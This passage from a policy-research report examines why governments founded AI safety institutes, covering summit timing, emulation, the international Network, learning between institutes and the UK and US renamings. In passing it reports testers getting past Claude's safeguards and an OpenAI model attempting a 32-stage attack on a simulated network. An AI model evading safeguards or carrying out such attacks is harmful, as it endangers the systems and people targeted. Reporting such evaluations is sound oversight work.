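| India | 30 Jan 2025 | 11 days before Paris | Yes |
| France | 31 Jan 2025 | 10 days before Paris | Yes |

Six of the seven are inside. Suppose that each institute was equally likely to start on any day, whatever the others did. If p is the share of days inside the windows, the probability that at least six of seven would fall inside is:

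7 × p⁶ × (1 − p) + p⁷

With p = 90/484, this gives about 0.0002, or one in 4,000. On its own, that looks like overwhelming evidence that the meetings mattered.

The result depends heavily on choices that reasonable researchers could make differently:

| Dates | Meetings and window | Share of days | Inside | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | All three, 14 days | 18.6% | 6 of 7 | 0.0002 |
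| Main rule | All three, 7 days | 9.9% | 3 of 7 | 0.025 |
| First announcement | All three, 14 days | 18.6% | 4 of 7 | 0.026 |
| First announcement | Seoul and Paris, 14 days | 12.4% | 4 of 7 | 0.006 |
| Main rule | Seoul and Paris, 14 days | 12.4% | 4 of 7 | 0.006 |
| Main rule, but EU on 24 Jan 2024 | Seoul and Paris, 14 days | 12.4% | 3 of 7 | 0.045 |

There is a good case for each of these changes. The San Francisco event was a working meeting of experts, not a summit, and Canada and South Korea had announced their plans months before it. The European Commission decided to set up its AI Office on 24 January 2024, four months before presenting it publicly. With one-week windows, Canada falls outside by one day.

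The probability of the same pattern occurring by chance rises from 0.0002 in the first row to 0.045 in the last. The last value is just below 0.05, the conventional limit for statistical significance.

### What the dates cannot show

The calculation wrongly treats the seven cases as independent. India and France announced their institutes one day apart, shortly before a summit they co-chaired. Counting the two announcements as one event leaves six cases. In the last row of the table, two of the six would fall inside, and the probability would rise to 0.16. The probability in the first row would still be 0.001.

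The choice of windows may also be biased, because the dates were already known when the test was designed. A two-week window is just wide enough to include India and France, and counting the San Francisco meeting adds Canada and Korea. A fair test would fix the meetings and windows in advance and apply them to later adopters, but there have been too few of those.

A researcher could easily make Australia fit the theory by counting more meetings as summits. The Australian government announced its institute on 25 November 2025, more than nine months after the Paris summit and almost three months before Delhi, so it looks like an exception if only those summits count. But the Network met in San Diego in early December. Anyone who counts the San Francisco meeting as a summit should count San Diego too, which puts Australia's announcement inside a window.

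Even if every announcement fell close to a summit, that would not show that the summits caused the decisions, because ministers choose when to announce them. The calculation also assumes that an announcement is equally likely on any day, although governments make few at weekends or during holidays.

The test can also miss real effects. Japan took part in the testing session at Bletchley and announced its institute within weeks, but Japan falls outside every window. The Australian briefing of November 2025 cited commitments made at Bletchley two years earlier, so a summit may influence a decision long after it ends.

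### Decisions before and after the summits

Canada provides the clearest evidence that a meeting affected when an institute opened but not the decision to create it. The government promised the institute in its April 2024 budget, and UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), written shortly before the Seoul summit, announced a partnership with it. The institute opened six months later. The San Francisco meeting may have encouraged Canada to open it by mid-November, but the government had already committed itself.

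France is similar. It already had an evaluation programme, and CSIS suggested months before the Paris summit that France might use the occasion to name an official institute. France named one ten days before the summit. The summit gave governments little new reason to found a testing body, so it makes more sense as a deadline for France than as the cause of its decision.

The EU would have needed its AI Office for the AI Act even without any summit, but the office appears to have gained its extra role as a safety institute because of the Seoul summit.

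Singapore and South Korea, which both acted during the Seoul summit, are the best candidates for a direct effect. Neither is known to have planned an institute earlier, though their internal papers might show otherwise.

Summit hosts had a particular reason to found an institute, since it would have been awkward to praise other countries' institutes without having one. The UK announced its institute six days before the Bletchley summit, Korea at the Seoul summit, and France shortly before the Paris summit. India announced its institute more than a year before hosting the Delhi summit. But governments that already cared about AI were also more likely to offer to host, so that interest may have led them both to host and to found an institute.

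The membership of the group that discussed testing at Bletchley is better evidence for coordination than the timing of the summits. Nine of its eleven members set up institutes. Of the other 18 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only India is known to have done so, although few of these 18 have been examined as closely. The governments in the testing group promised to invest in public testing capability before any of the later seven institutes was founded, and they then signed the statement at Seoul.

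Selection could explain much of this difference. The group consisted of the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, all rich and most with strong technical agencies. Even without a summit, they would have been more likely than Rwanda or Chile to found an institute. The British hosts may have invited them for that reason.

Germany and Italy belonged to the group and signed at Seoul, but neither had an institute when the Network first met. As EU members, they had a partial substitute in the AI Office, but so did France, which still created its own institute. Of the 27 countries whose ministers signed the wider Seoul statement, 18 have no confirmed institute, so signing was a weak predictor of adoption outside the smaller group.

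The evidence suggests that the summits played a limited role. They affected when most governments acted, and probably led Singapore and Korea to create institutes in 2024 and the EU to give its office the extra role. The evidence that they caused the decisions in Canada, France or India is weak.

### What members gained from the Network

*Safer together*, an article written before the San Francisco meeting, listed ways an institute could benefit from partners. Institutes could share knowledge, specialise, respond to incidents together and recognise each other's tests, so that a company would not have to repeat them in every country.

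The joint tests did provide some benefits that grow with the number of members, as the theory of coordination requires. Singapore might not have found its error of more than six points on the mathematics problems if the British and American scores had not differed. The language test needed readers of Farsi, Korean and Kiswahili, whom no single institute could easily have supplied.

They were uneven, however, as the roles that Adan and colleagues recorded in the three exercises show:

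| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Led all or part | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The reports may leave out some smaller contributions, and the pilot's report lists only its three leaders. Still, the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new test tasks in 2025, but Singapore ran them. Canada was in a similar position, so a lack of money is not the only explanation, and Canada may have chosen its role.

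Several of the larger benefits have yet to appear. The pilot and the language test used models that anyone could download, so taking part did not give a new institute access to unreleased ones. In November 2026, the Korean institute's director was still only hoping for mutual recognition of tests, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI rather than from another member.

The US benefited in a different way, as the Network based much of its first guidance on a NIST document. In February 2026, NIST wrote that the US institute would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". The other nine members tested agents without the US, so the joint work did not depend on American participation in every exercise.

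A government also didn't need an institute to receive most of these benefits. Australia ran models in two exercises before it announced an institute, and Kenya took part without a clearly documented one. Institutes could work together outside the Network too. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, the EU and the US agreed to develop testing tools together, according to the Atlantic Council.

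Five governments had announced their bodies before the Seoul summit, so the Network's results cannot have influenced them, and only the pilot was complete when India and France announced theirs. Governments may have expected larger benefits than they received, and some probably wanted to join the Network whatever it produced. Adan and colleagues warned in 2024 that it could be wasteful for every country to found an institute just to join.

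## Testing whether countries copied a model because it was expected of them

A government that founds an institute mainly to join the Network is already close to emulation. A government seeking coordination needs partners who do useful work, whereas one engaged in emulation would want an institute because other countries have one, even if the Network never ran a test.

Emulation should leave four signs:

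- Institutes have similar names and mission texts although their countries need different things.
- Countries without a frontier developer found institutes too.
- Ministers justify the institute by pointing to other countries or to their own country's standing.
- Officials pay little attention to what earlier institutes have achieved.

Each sign also has an explanation other than conformity. Only the US and, through Google DeepMind in London, the UK clearly had a frontier AI developer when they founded their institutes. But countries that import AI models also have good reason to study the models' risks, just as a country without a drug industry still checks the medicines it buys.

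### Why organisations and states grow alike

The standard sociological account comes from DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983). They describe the paradox that, once a set of organisations forms a recognised field, managers who try to change their own organisation for good reasons make it more like the others. Three processes lead to this. In the coercive process, an organisation gives in to pressure from organisations it depends on. In the mimetic process, it copies a model because its goals are vague or nobody understands the technology well. In the normative process, members of one profession carry the same ideas into every organisation that hires them.

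The mimetic process fits AI testing in 2023 well, since no government knew what a good testing body looked like. The normative process may matter as much. IAPS notes that safety evaluation took off in companies and a few non-profits in late 2022 and early 2023, before any institute existed. The US institute then recruited Paul Christiano, and the UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, both prominent researchers who had worked at OpenAI. Two institutes that hire from the same small profession will run similar tests even if neither copies the other.

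Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997), in *World Society and the Nation-State*, apply similar reasoning to whole countries. They imagine explorers finding an unknown society on an island, and argue that it would soon have ministries, a census, economic statistics and a school system much like everyone else's. One could predict this without knowing the society's history, because there are already worldwide models of what a proper state has, and experts and international organisations are ready to explain them. Officials therefore follow these models more than they design a government themselves.

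One of their examples comes from the 1950s, when statisticians at UNESCO, the UN's education agency, reported enrolments as if every country had six years of primary school and two three-year stages of secondary school. They did this to make the figures comparable. Many countries later organised their schools that way, generally without asking whether it suited them.

Meyer and colleagues also show how to test the idea, using women's entry into universities. If economic need had driven it, women's enrolment should have grown mainly in developed economies. Instead, it grew rapidly almost everywhere at about the same time, which suggests a common cause outside the countries themselves.

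AI safety institutes fail the strong form of this test. In October 2024, IAPS observed that only high-income nations had founded them, and India is still the only adopter outside that group. If countries were copying a world model of the kind Meyer and colleagues describe, many poorer countries should have adopted it too, because a new office with a modern title is cheaper than a working laboratory. The model may be too new to have spread that far. UNESCO's campaign to make countries promote science also failed until its advocates presented science as a condition of national development. IAPS suggested that a second wave of institutes, with more emphasis on innovation and the benefits of AI, could similarly appeal to developing countries. India's institute, announced in January 2025, fits that description.

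### What happened with regulatory agencies

Governments had copied a type of public body from one another before. Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín (2011), in *The global diffusion of regulatory agencies*, recorded when 48 countries set up autonomous regulators in 15 sectors, such as electricity, pensions and food safety, between 1966 and 2007. The Bulgarian economist Атанасов summarises their figures in *Актуално емпирично изследване върху процеса на регулаторната агенцификация в света*. Governments created fewer than five regulators a year until the 1980s and more than 20 a year at the peaks between 1995 and 2001. By the end of 2007, about 73% of the 720 country-sector pairs had an autonomous regulator.

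Jordana and colleagues distinguished four channels through which earlier agencies influenced later ones. A government could follow agencies in the same sector abroad, in other sectors at home, in countries that mattered to it, or in sectors that mattered. They found that the influence of these channels changed as agencies spread.

Japan, South Korea and the US all put their AI safety institutes inside existing agencies, so domestic models influenced the institutes' structures as much as the British model did.

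The comparison has limits. Jordana and colleagues left out units inside ministries, which would exclude the British, Canadian and Australian institutes. They also found that public bodies were merged or renamed but almost never closed, so survival is weak evidence that a body works.

In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, Gilardi (2005) tried to separate imitation from need. He studied seven fields of regulation in 17 West European countries from about 1950 to 2002. To measure need, he recorded whether a government had privatised its utilities or opened them to competition, because investors want a regulator that politicians cannot easily overrule. He also measured pressure from EU directives and the risk that a government would lose office to opponents who might undo its policies. To measure imitation, he used the share of possible agencies that already existed the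 year before.

His model estimates the hazard, which is roughly the probability that a country without an agency in a field creates one that year. When the share of existing agencies in similar fields rises by Δs and everything else stays the same, the hazard changes by this factor:

e^(2.835 × Δs)

A rise from 10% to 90% makes a new agency almost ten times as likely (e^2.27). Privatisation more than tripled the hazard, and one EU telecoms directive raised it more than tenfold. Gilardi concluded that emulation added to the practical reasons for creating agencies rather than replacing them. *The rise of the regulatory state in Latin America* (2004) also found some support for emulation.

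Gilardi's measure of emulation, which he calls simple, treats every existing agency alike, whether it succeeded or failed, so he accepts that it cannot show learning. The measure also rises along with anything else that grows over time, such as contact between regulators, so some of the apparent effect of emulation may come from causes that nobody measured.

Ten adopters are too few for such a model. For AI institutes, his measure still raises the useful question of which countries a government compares itself with. Fewer than 5% of the world's countries have an institute, so it is not a normal part of a modern state. But nine of the eleven governments in the testing group at Bletchley have one, so a Canadian or Australian minister in that group would have seen something close to a norm.

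### The first-wave study of October 2024

IAPS made the most direct early comparison of the institutes. It sorted the activities described in official pages, strategy papers and slides by function, and quoted the British, American and Japanese goals side by side. It did not give coding rules or explain how it chose the passages. It took most of its overview of budgets and activities from CFG, so the two comparisons are not independent.

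The British, American and Japanese institutes were all government bodies that employed technical specialists and focused on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general. IAPS also described them as small and fairly free of bureaucracy, but the Japanese institute later complained about its layers of governance.

The institutes differed greatly. The British institute had published substantial work on evaluations, while the US institute had the most detailed plans. The Japanese institute had said it would not do research and development, and planned to use results from partners abroad. The US institute was part of the national standards agency, whereas Britain left standard-setting to a separate hub led by the Alan Turing Institute.

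IAPS writes that the UK process leading up to Bletchley "heavily influenced" all three bodies. This is the study's strongest statement in favour of diffusion, but IAPS does not trace the influence through documents and leaves the question of why institutes emerged to others. It also chose the members of its "first wave" because they were alike, so a list of their common features describes that group well but cannot show that institutes in general are more alike than one would expect.

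### Comparing the founding texts

A fairer comparison includes every government that adopted the model and uses texts from around the time each institute was founded. Researchers first list the functions an institute might have, then mark which ones each text contains. They separately record the institute's name, any distinctive phrases, the reasons given and every reference to another country. The dates of the texts show which governments could have borrowed from which. Researchers also need texts from other organizations, such as the plans of a non-profit evaluator, to identify wording that is common across the field.

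The table does this for six institutes. Some of the texts date from months after an institute's founding, when it first described its work in detail.

| Institute | Name | Main functions | Local additions | Other countries in the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Safety Institute | Tests, research, sharing information | A mission to "minimise surprise" | To be the first in the world |
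| US | Same | Guidelines, benchmarks, tests | Consortium; guidance for regulators | To work with the UK institute |
| Japan | Same | Surveys, evaluation methods, standards | A hub for Japanese industry | "Growing international interest" |
| Singapore | Same, as a second title | Tests, safe design, labelling of AI content | Earlier work on data protection | To fill gaps in global research |
| India | Same, with "IndiaAI" | Research through partners | Indian languages and social conditions | Unclear |
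| Australia | Same | Tests, research, advice to agencies | Support for existing regulators | Bletchley, Seoul and Paris |

The name is the most clearly copied feature. Eight of ten adopters chose almost the same three words, even though, as IAPS points out, governments often give quite different names to bodies that do similar work. For example, Brazil has a Ministry of the Environment and Climate Change, the US an Environmental Protection Agency, and France a Ministry for the Ecological Transition.

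Coders can measure how far the functions overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of functions two texts share by the number that appear in either:

J = shared functions / functions in either text

Suppose the list has six functions: running tests, doing research, writing standards, advising government, linking companies with researchers, and working with other countries. On one reading, the British texts include all but writing standards, the American texts include all six, and the Japanese texts include all but running tests and doing research. The index is then 5/6 (0.83) for Britain and the US, 4/6 (0.67) for the US and Japan, and 3/6 (0.5) for Britain and Japan.

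This result is consistent with Japan having borrowed mostly from NIST, but it depends on small coding decisions. If a coder counts Japan's "examining evaluation methods" as running tests, the British and Japanese texts score 0.67. Broad headings also make unrelated organisations look similar, since many university AI centres could claim four of the six.

Shared phrases can also mislead, even though they look like firmer evidence. In its strategy, the US institute promised to advance the "science of AI safety", and Britain and Canada called their agreement a "Science of AI Safety Partnership". IAPS dates both documents to 20 May 2024. The next day, eleven governments signed the Seoul statement on "AI Safety Science", and Singapore's institute now also refers to the global science of AI safety. One country may have copied another's wording, but officials preparing the same summit probably also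 read one another's drafts. The shared phrase is evidence that the governments were in contact, but not of whether they were emulating one another or coordinating.

Two institutes may also seem to have copied each other when both drew on a common source, such as the Bletchley Declaration, which names cyber security and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Translation can hide differences too. Japan's English slides are written for foreign readers and use their terms, and the outward-facing Chinese association has an English name that differs from its Chinese one. Web pages also change, so the British goals that IAPS quotes from a page it read in September 2024 may differ from those at the institute's launch ten months earlier.

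The reasons ministers give need the same caution. Australian officials presented their institute as a way to reaffirm commitments made at three summits, which could reflect concern for the country's standing or an intention to keep a joint promise. Tim Ayres compared the institute with the British and Canadian ones in reply to a senator who had brought them up. Governments can also mention other countries out of politeness to a summit host, even when those countries had no influence, and a government that did copy another may prefer not to say so.

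Early on, governments said almost nothing about existing institutes' results when explaining why they were creating their own, as we would expect if they were emulating others. But they had few results to cite, since even in October 2024 only the British institute had published much about its evaluations. Governments that wanted partners would also have had to act without results.

### The Network and the shared technical problem

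A similar name does not appear to have been a condition of joining the Network, since France and the EU joined under other names and Australia joined a year before it had an institute. Japan chose a similar name before anyone had proposed a network. However, governments that acted in mid-2024 could not be sure of the rules, because the members adopted their mission statement only that November. A familiar name also has a modest practical use, because it helps foreign officials and companies work out whom to call.

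The technical problem better explains why the institutes have similar functions. Anyone who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyber attack has to test it, which takes specialists, computers and access to the model. Shared tools, such as the British software Inspect, make the tests even more alike. But a government could have given this work to its cyber agency without creating a new institute or title, and the technical problem does not explain why so few did.

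### How much emulation explains

Japan offers the best evidence for emulation. It announced an institute within weeks of the British and American announcements, when the British institute was just starting work and the American one had not yet opened. Japan had no frontier AI developer, but it used the same name for its institute and cited international interest as the reason for the launch. The institute did not plan to do its own research, and its staff remained small. Singapore is almost as good an example, because it mainly added the title to a research centre it already had.

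The case against emulation rests on what the institutes do. Japan's crosswalk with NIST and its guides for companies took far more work than a symbolic gesture would have. India built its programme around its own languages. Australia gave three of its four teams tasks that follow from its reliance on existing regulators. France and the EU did not use the name "AI safety institute", although both had as much reason as anyone to want to look respectable at a summit. These differences count against the idea that governments mainly wanted to look alike. They do not prove that the governments decided independently, because convergence is, as Braun and Gilardi warn, only one possible result of diffusion.

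Emulation probably explains why so many governments had the idea of an "AI safety institute" and used that name. It explains much less of the institutes' design, which followed domestic agencies and needs. It is harder to tell how much emulation added to the decision to act, because Japan, Canada and Australia met the governments they might have wanted to resemble at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and those meetings could also have influenced them.

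Internal government papers could help distinguish emulation from coordination. A draft showing that officials considered a new unit in the cyber agency, but chose an institute because allies had one, would be strong evidence of emulation. If they chose it because they needed a body that could exchange test results with Britain and the United States, the decision would count as coordination.

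## Testing whether countries learned from earlier institutes

A government can copy the first AI safety institutes, or join them in a network, without knowing whether they do any good. It has learned from them only if their results were available, its officials saw those results before deciding, and the results changed what the officials believed or built.

To learn whether an institute is worth having, a country needs evidence of what earlier ones achieved, such as a flaw that a company repaired because of a test. Practical knowledge about running one, such as how to recruit engineers on government pay, is available much sooner. A team that has spent six months hiring can advise others on hiring long before anyone knows whether its tests have made a model safer.

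### What later governments could have read

The table compares the first public sign of each decision with what the British and American institutes had published by then. Officials presumably decided somewhat earlier, so the table may overstate how much they could have read before deciding.

| Government | Decision public | Public record by then |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Late 2023 | British founding paper and taskforce reports; American plans |
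| EU | January 2024 | Little more |
| Canada | April 2024 | British statements that testing had begun; no American results |
| South Korea, Singapore | 21 and 22 May 2024 | Inspect; first British test results; an American strategy |
| India, France | 30 and 31 January 2025 | Joint reports on Claude and o1 |
| Australia | November 2025 | Two years of British work, including a research agenda |

Before mid-May 2024, governments could read plans and progress reports but hardly any findings. In April, Donelan told the UK Parliament that her institute was carrying out the world's first government evaluations of advanced AI and would share its progress globally. TIME quoted her that month as saying that the Americans could "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their own institute. The British institute published its first test results on 20 May, without naming the models. President Yoon Suk-yeol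 announced the Korean institute on 21 May, and Singapore designated its own on 22 May.

Yoon said that Korea would pursue an institute to join the global network, according to Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. The article also mentions that the US, the UK and Japan already had institutes. An official in Yoon's office traced the plan to a 9 April initiative that made AI safety a priority, and said that the government was still discussing the institute's location and funding. Korea's interest therefore predated the summit, but none of these reasons refers to anything an institute had achieved.

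Canada is the best candidate for a country that learned early from another institute, because it may have seen test results that the public had not. The Logic reported in April 2024 that Ottawa was considering its own institute. It also reported that Donelan had said in January that the UK would share information about its tests and their results with Canada. Later in April, the Canadian government promised money for an institute. This order of events is consistent with learning, but it is not known whether Canada received any results or whether they changed anyone's mind.

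### How much the early record should have mattered

Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate this. Officials start with some odds that an institute is worth its cost and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if worth it) / P(evidence if not worth it)

Suppose a government starts with even odds, or 1 to 1. Evidence with a ratio of 1.2 raises the odds to 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. Evidence with a ratio of 4 raises the probability to 4/5, or 80%.

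A well-funded new institute will hire people, publish progress reports and announce that testing has begun, whether or not it later proves worth the cost. If the chance of seeing all this is 90% for a worthwhile institute and 75% for a wasteful one, the public record of early 2024 supports a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favor of the view that the institute is worthwhile.

A ratio of 4 would require a result that a wasteful institute rarely produces, such as finding a dangerous flaw that everyone else had missed and that the company then fixed before release. A worthwhile institute might, for example, have a 40% chance of doing this in its first months, and a wasteful one a 10% chance. Neither institute had published anything like this by April 2024.

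More announcements would not have helped much, because press releases about the same institute are not independent evidence. Eight independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise a 50% probability to 81%, but eight press releases about one institute would raise it by less.

Weak evidence can still lead a government to act if it was already close to doing so. If ministers will found an institute once they are 60% sure of its value, and they are already 58% sure, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 makes them 62% sure. They would have learned something, but whatever had made them 58% sure would explain most of their decision.

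India and France had stronger evidence available, since the report on Claude described testers getting past the model's safeguards. But that weakness was already known from other systems, and the reports came out only after the models were released. The testers also had early access, which a new Indian or French institute could not count on. A British success was therefore weaker evidence for an Indian institute than for the British one, and a ratio closer to 1.2 than to 4 still seems right.

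### Partnerships and staff

There is much better evidence that governments learned how to run an institute. Canada, Korea and Australia each opened one six or seven months after promising it, which gave them time to study the existing ones.

Britain offered Canada help during this period. The UK Government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, dated 20 May 2024, provided for secondments, joint research and shared priority access to a new British computing resource. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* adds that the two governments would create ways to share expertise on testing and settle more details as Canada's plans developed.

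Canada nevertheless built an institute that mainly funds research, unlike the British testing team. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published in October, describes the partnership as combining Canadian research with British expertise in testing. That division of labour fits coordination better than learning. In the renewal, the two countries also say they will be "exploring" staff exchanges, almost 29 months after they announced the secondments. Some staff may have moved in the meantime, but exchanges do not seem to have become routine.

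Governments signed several similar agreements in 2026. *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI* (Ayres and Charlton) reports that the two countries agreed to exchange staff and develop testing methods together. *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (Canada NewsWire, 2026) reports that the Canadian and Korean institutes agreed in July to exchange information on methods and tools. Korea had promised agreements with Canada and four other countries when its institute opened in November 2024, according to Asia Economy, so the one with Canada took more than 19 months. Such agreements make learning easier, but they don't show that either side changed anything.

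*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information by the risk of sharing it with the Network. Tools like Inspect and advice on building an institute are safe to share by default. Detailed testing methods need case-by-case decisions because they could help someone draw dangerous abilities out of a model. Results from unreleased models should normally stay out of the Network, though close allies might receive them. If the British and American institutes follow this advice, practical knowledge will spread easily, but few governments will see the results from unreleased models, which are the best evidence on whether an institute is worth having.

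Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in passing that other countries set up their institutes "often with UK assistance", but give no details of the help. Japan's use of NIST's risk framework is better documented, but the framework predates the American institute, so Japan was learning from a long-established standards agency.

### The spread of Inspect

Inspect, the British testing software, is the most widely used product of any institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US. It comes with more than 100 ready-made tests, according to the blog hey.paris. A new institute that adopts Inspect can start with these tests and save its engineers months of programming.

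Institutes may choose Inspect because they have seen that it works or have compared it with other software and found it better, which would be learning from Britain. They may also choose it to coordinate with partners whose results would otherwise be hard to compare with their own. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, argued for coordination when he promoted Inspect as a shared approach that would let institutes work together. Many institutes probably had both reasons.

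Non-profits and a laboratory in Shanghai also use Inspect, so its spread is not evidence that governments learned from earlier institutes whether to found their own. Widespread use of Inspect could even make later learning harder. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes share so much that nobody independently checks a method. The Network's first joint test exposed errors only because the three teams had set up their tests differently.

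### Korea's comparisons with other institutes

Later decisions should show more learning, because more results from earlier institutes are available. According to its *AI Safety Policy*, the Korea AI Safety Institute has a policy team whose tasks include analysing other countries' safety standards and governance.

In August 2026, Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reported that the institute had never tested a model before release. The newspaper contrasted this with the US, where five companies were taking part in pre-release tests and the White House had discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with some models.

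The science ministry replied that Korea was ahead in publishing results. It counted only two published evaluations of commercial models by the UK, both done with the US, and none by Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France or Australia. The British figure looks too low, unless the ministry defined such evaluations very narrowly. The same article describes a British report on an OpenAI model that attempted a 32-stage attack on a simulated company network. The model succeeded in two of ten attempts, and the institute estimated that the task would take experts about 20 hours.

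The ministry had plenty of foreign experience to draw on, but it used its comparison to defend what Korea was already doing. It did not answer when asked whether it would introduce American-style testing. This is a poor example of learning. Lee Jeong-heon's comparison in September dealt more with what other institutes have than with what they have achieved. The Korean institute's plans are more promising. Kim Myung-joo wants to watch a model carry out a whole attack, much as the British did with their simulated network. If his planning papers cite the British test, that would be clear evidence that one institute learned how to test from another.

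### Australia's late start

When Australia announced its institute, it had far more to learn from than any earlier adopter. But the UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre in Sydney, wrote that the announcement confirmed the country's 2024 commitment to join the Network. Like the summit promises in the ministers' briefing, this suggests that Australia wanted an institute to coordinate with other countries, although British results may have made it easier to approve.

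Australia shows much stronger signs of learning how to run an institute. In his July 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton said that the "hard-won experience" of the British institute's first years would now flow directly into Australia's. The Australian institute's team already included people who had worked at the British institute and at Google DeepMind. Former staff can pass on what worked, along with failures that public reports often leave out. But they may also repeat familiar methods out of habit, so their presence alone does not prove that evidence shaped the design.

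The formal partnership came too late to influence the institute's basic structure. The government had settled the institute's budget before February 2026, when officials described its four teams. The two governments signed the partnership on 25 May, and Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* says the institute became operational on 2 June. The UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the agreement would "open the door" to staff exchanges, so any lessons passed on through them would affect the institute's later work.

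In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the Australian MP Kate Chaney drew a lesson for Australia's budget from Britain's results. She wrote that the British institute received early access to models, including Anthropic's Mythos, because it had 16 times the Australian institute's funding. The lesson may be wrong, because AI companies promised Britain access before its taskforce had tested anything. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, restoring access took 17 days. More money would help Australia hire testers, but it might not get them early access to models.

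hey.paris drew a different lesson from the United States. It argued that the American institute was vulnerable because it depended on the wishes of the administration, and that Australia should give its own a basis in law. The Australian government instead opened its institute without statutory powers. Officials may have considered the American case and decided that speed mattered more, or they may never have discussed it.

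### Reacting to an incident at home

Australian ministers decided on a regulator because of the Medicare breach, not because of evidence from another country's policy. They resemble the child in Shipan and Volden's example who learns by touching the hot burner rather than by watching someone else touch it.

The planned duty to report incidents quickly fits that explanation, since Albanese had complained that OpenAI took too long to tell his government. ABC News also quotes him as calling Australia a "first mover". If he is right, officials had no foreign results to study. The EU's AI Office already had the power to examine models, but had held it for only three months.

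An incident at home can also prompt officials to look abroad for ideas. For example, the EU's experience may have influenced Australia's choice to keep the tester separate from the regulator, and the government's secret review might show this. If Canada or Japan now adopts fast incident reporting because of what happened in Australia, that would be learning from abroad.

### Papers and interviews that could settle doubtful cases

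The most useful document would be a plan that officials revised after receiving a foreign result, with both versions and their dates. For each case, researchers need different papers:

- In Canada, the budget advice from January to April 2024 and a record of any test results that London sent.
- In Korea, the papers behind the April 2024 initiative and those that compared possible hosts before the government chose ETRI.
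- In Singapore, IMDA's advice on giving an existing research centre the new title.
- In India and France, the final briefings of January 2025, to see whether they cite the reports on Claude or o1.
- In Australia, the blacked-out passages of the November 2025 briefing, any earlier options papers and the review of the Medicare breach.

After a senator's request, a minister released emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age could tell from them what officials knew and when, sometimes to the minute. Similar records from before an institute's founding would show whether a British report reached the people who decided to create it.

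Interviews can fill gaps, but officials have a reason to say they learned, since it sounds better than saying they copied. Researchers should ask which finding changed the plan, what the plan was before and which option the government rejected. They should put the same questions to the British or American staff who gave the advice, and to former British staff now working in Australia. If both sides independently name the same finding and the same change, that is strong evidence that the country learned, even without a document.

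## How the UK and US changed their institutes' names and mandates

Both founding institutes have been renamed. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Their work has also changed, though often not at the same time as their names.

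### How to code a change

An institute's name and its work can change independently, so the name alone doesn't show whether the work has changed. Coders can track both by describing the institute before and after a given date under six headings: its name, the risks it says it deals with, its tasks, its staff, whom it reports to and what it publishes. They code each heading as "same", "changed" or "unclear", with a dated source.

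Ministers' statements are good evidence of an institute's name and the risks it is meant to address, but they don't reliably show what work it does. Any comparison of published work before and after a renaming needs to allow for a time lag, because a report that appears a month after the change was probably started before it. Researchers classifying the publications could compare those from the year before the change with those from a year starting six months after it.

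They can measure how far the subjects of the published work moved with an index of dissimilarity:

D = ½ × Σ |a − b|

For each subject, a is its share of the institute's reports before the change and b is its share afterwards. In an invented example, misuse rises from 50% to 60% of reports and loss of control from 20% to 25%, while harms to society fall from 20% to 10% and everything else from 10% to 5%. D is then 0.15, so 15% of the later reports would have to switch subjects to restore the old mix. The index leaves out secret work, and coders can't calculate it for an institute that has stopped publishing.

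Even a large D does not show that the renaming caused the shift. Models became much better at cyber attacks in 2025 and 2026, so any competent institute would have spent more time on cyber risks.

### Two refusals in Paris

Neither the UK nor the US signed the final statement of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, but they gave nearly opposite reasons. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The American delegation did not include staff from the US institute.

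Some observers suspected Britain of following Washington. The prime minister's spokesman denied it and said he was not aware of the American reasons. The suspicion is hard to rule out, because Keir Starmer's government wanted good relations with President Trump and investment from American AI companies. But Britain renamed its institute three days after the summit, almost four months before the Americans renamed theirs, so it could not have been copying the American change, though it may have anticipated what Washington would like.

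### From safety to security in Britain

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025, during the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Ministers also said the institute would not work on freedom of speech or bias.

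Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work would not change. This was wrong according to the founding plans, which had included bias, but it was close to the truth in practice because the joint tests of late 2024 had not covered bias.

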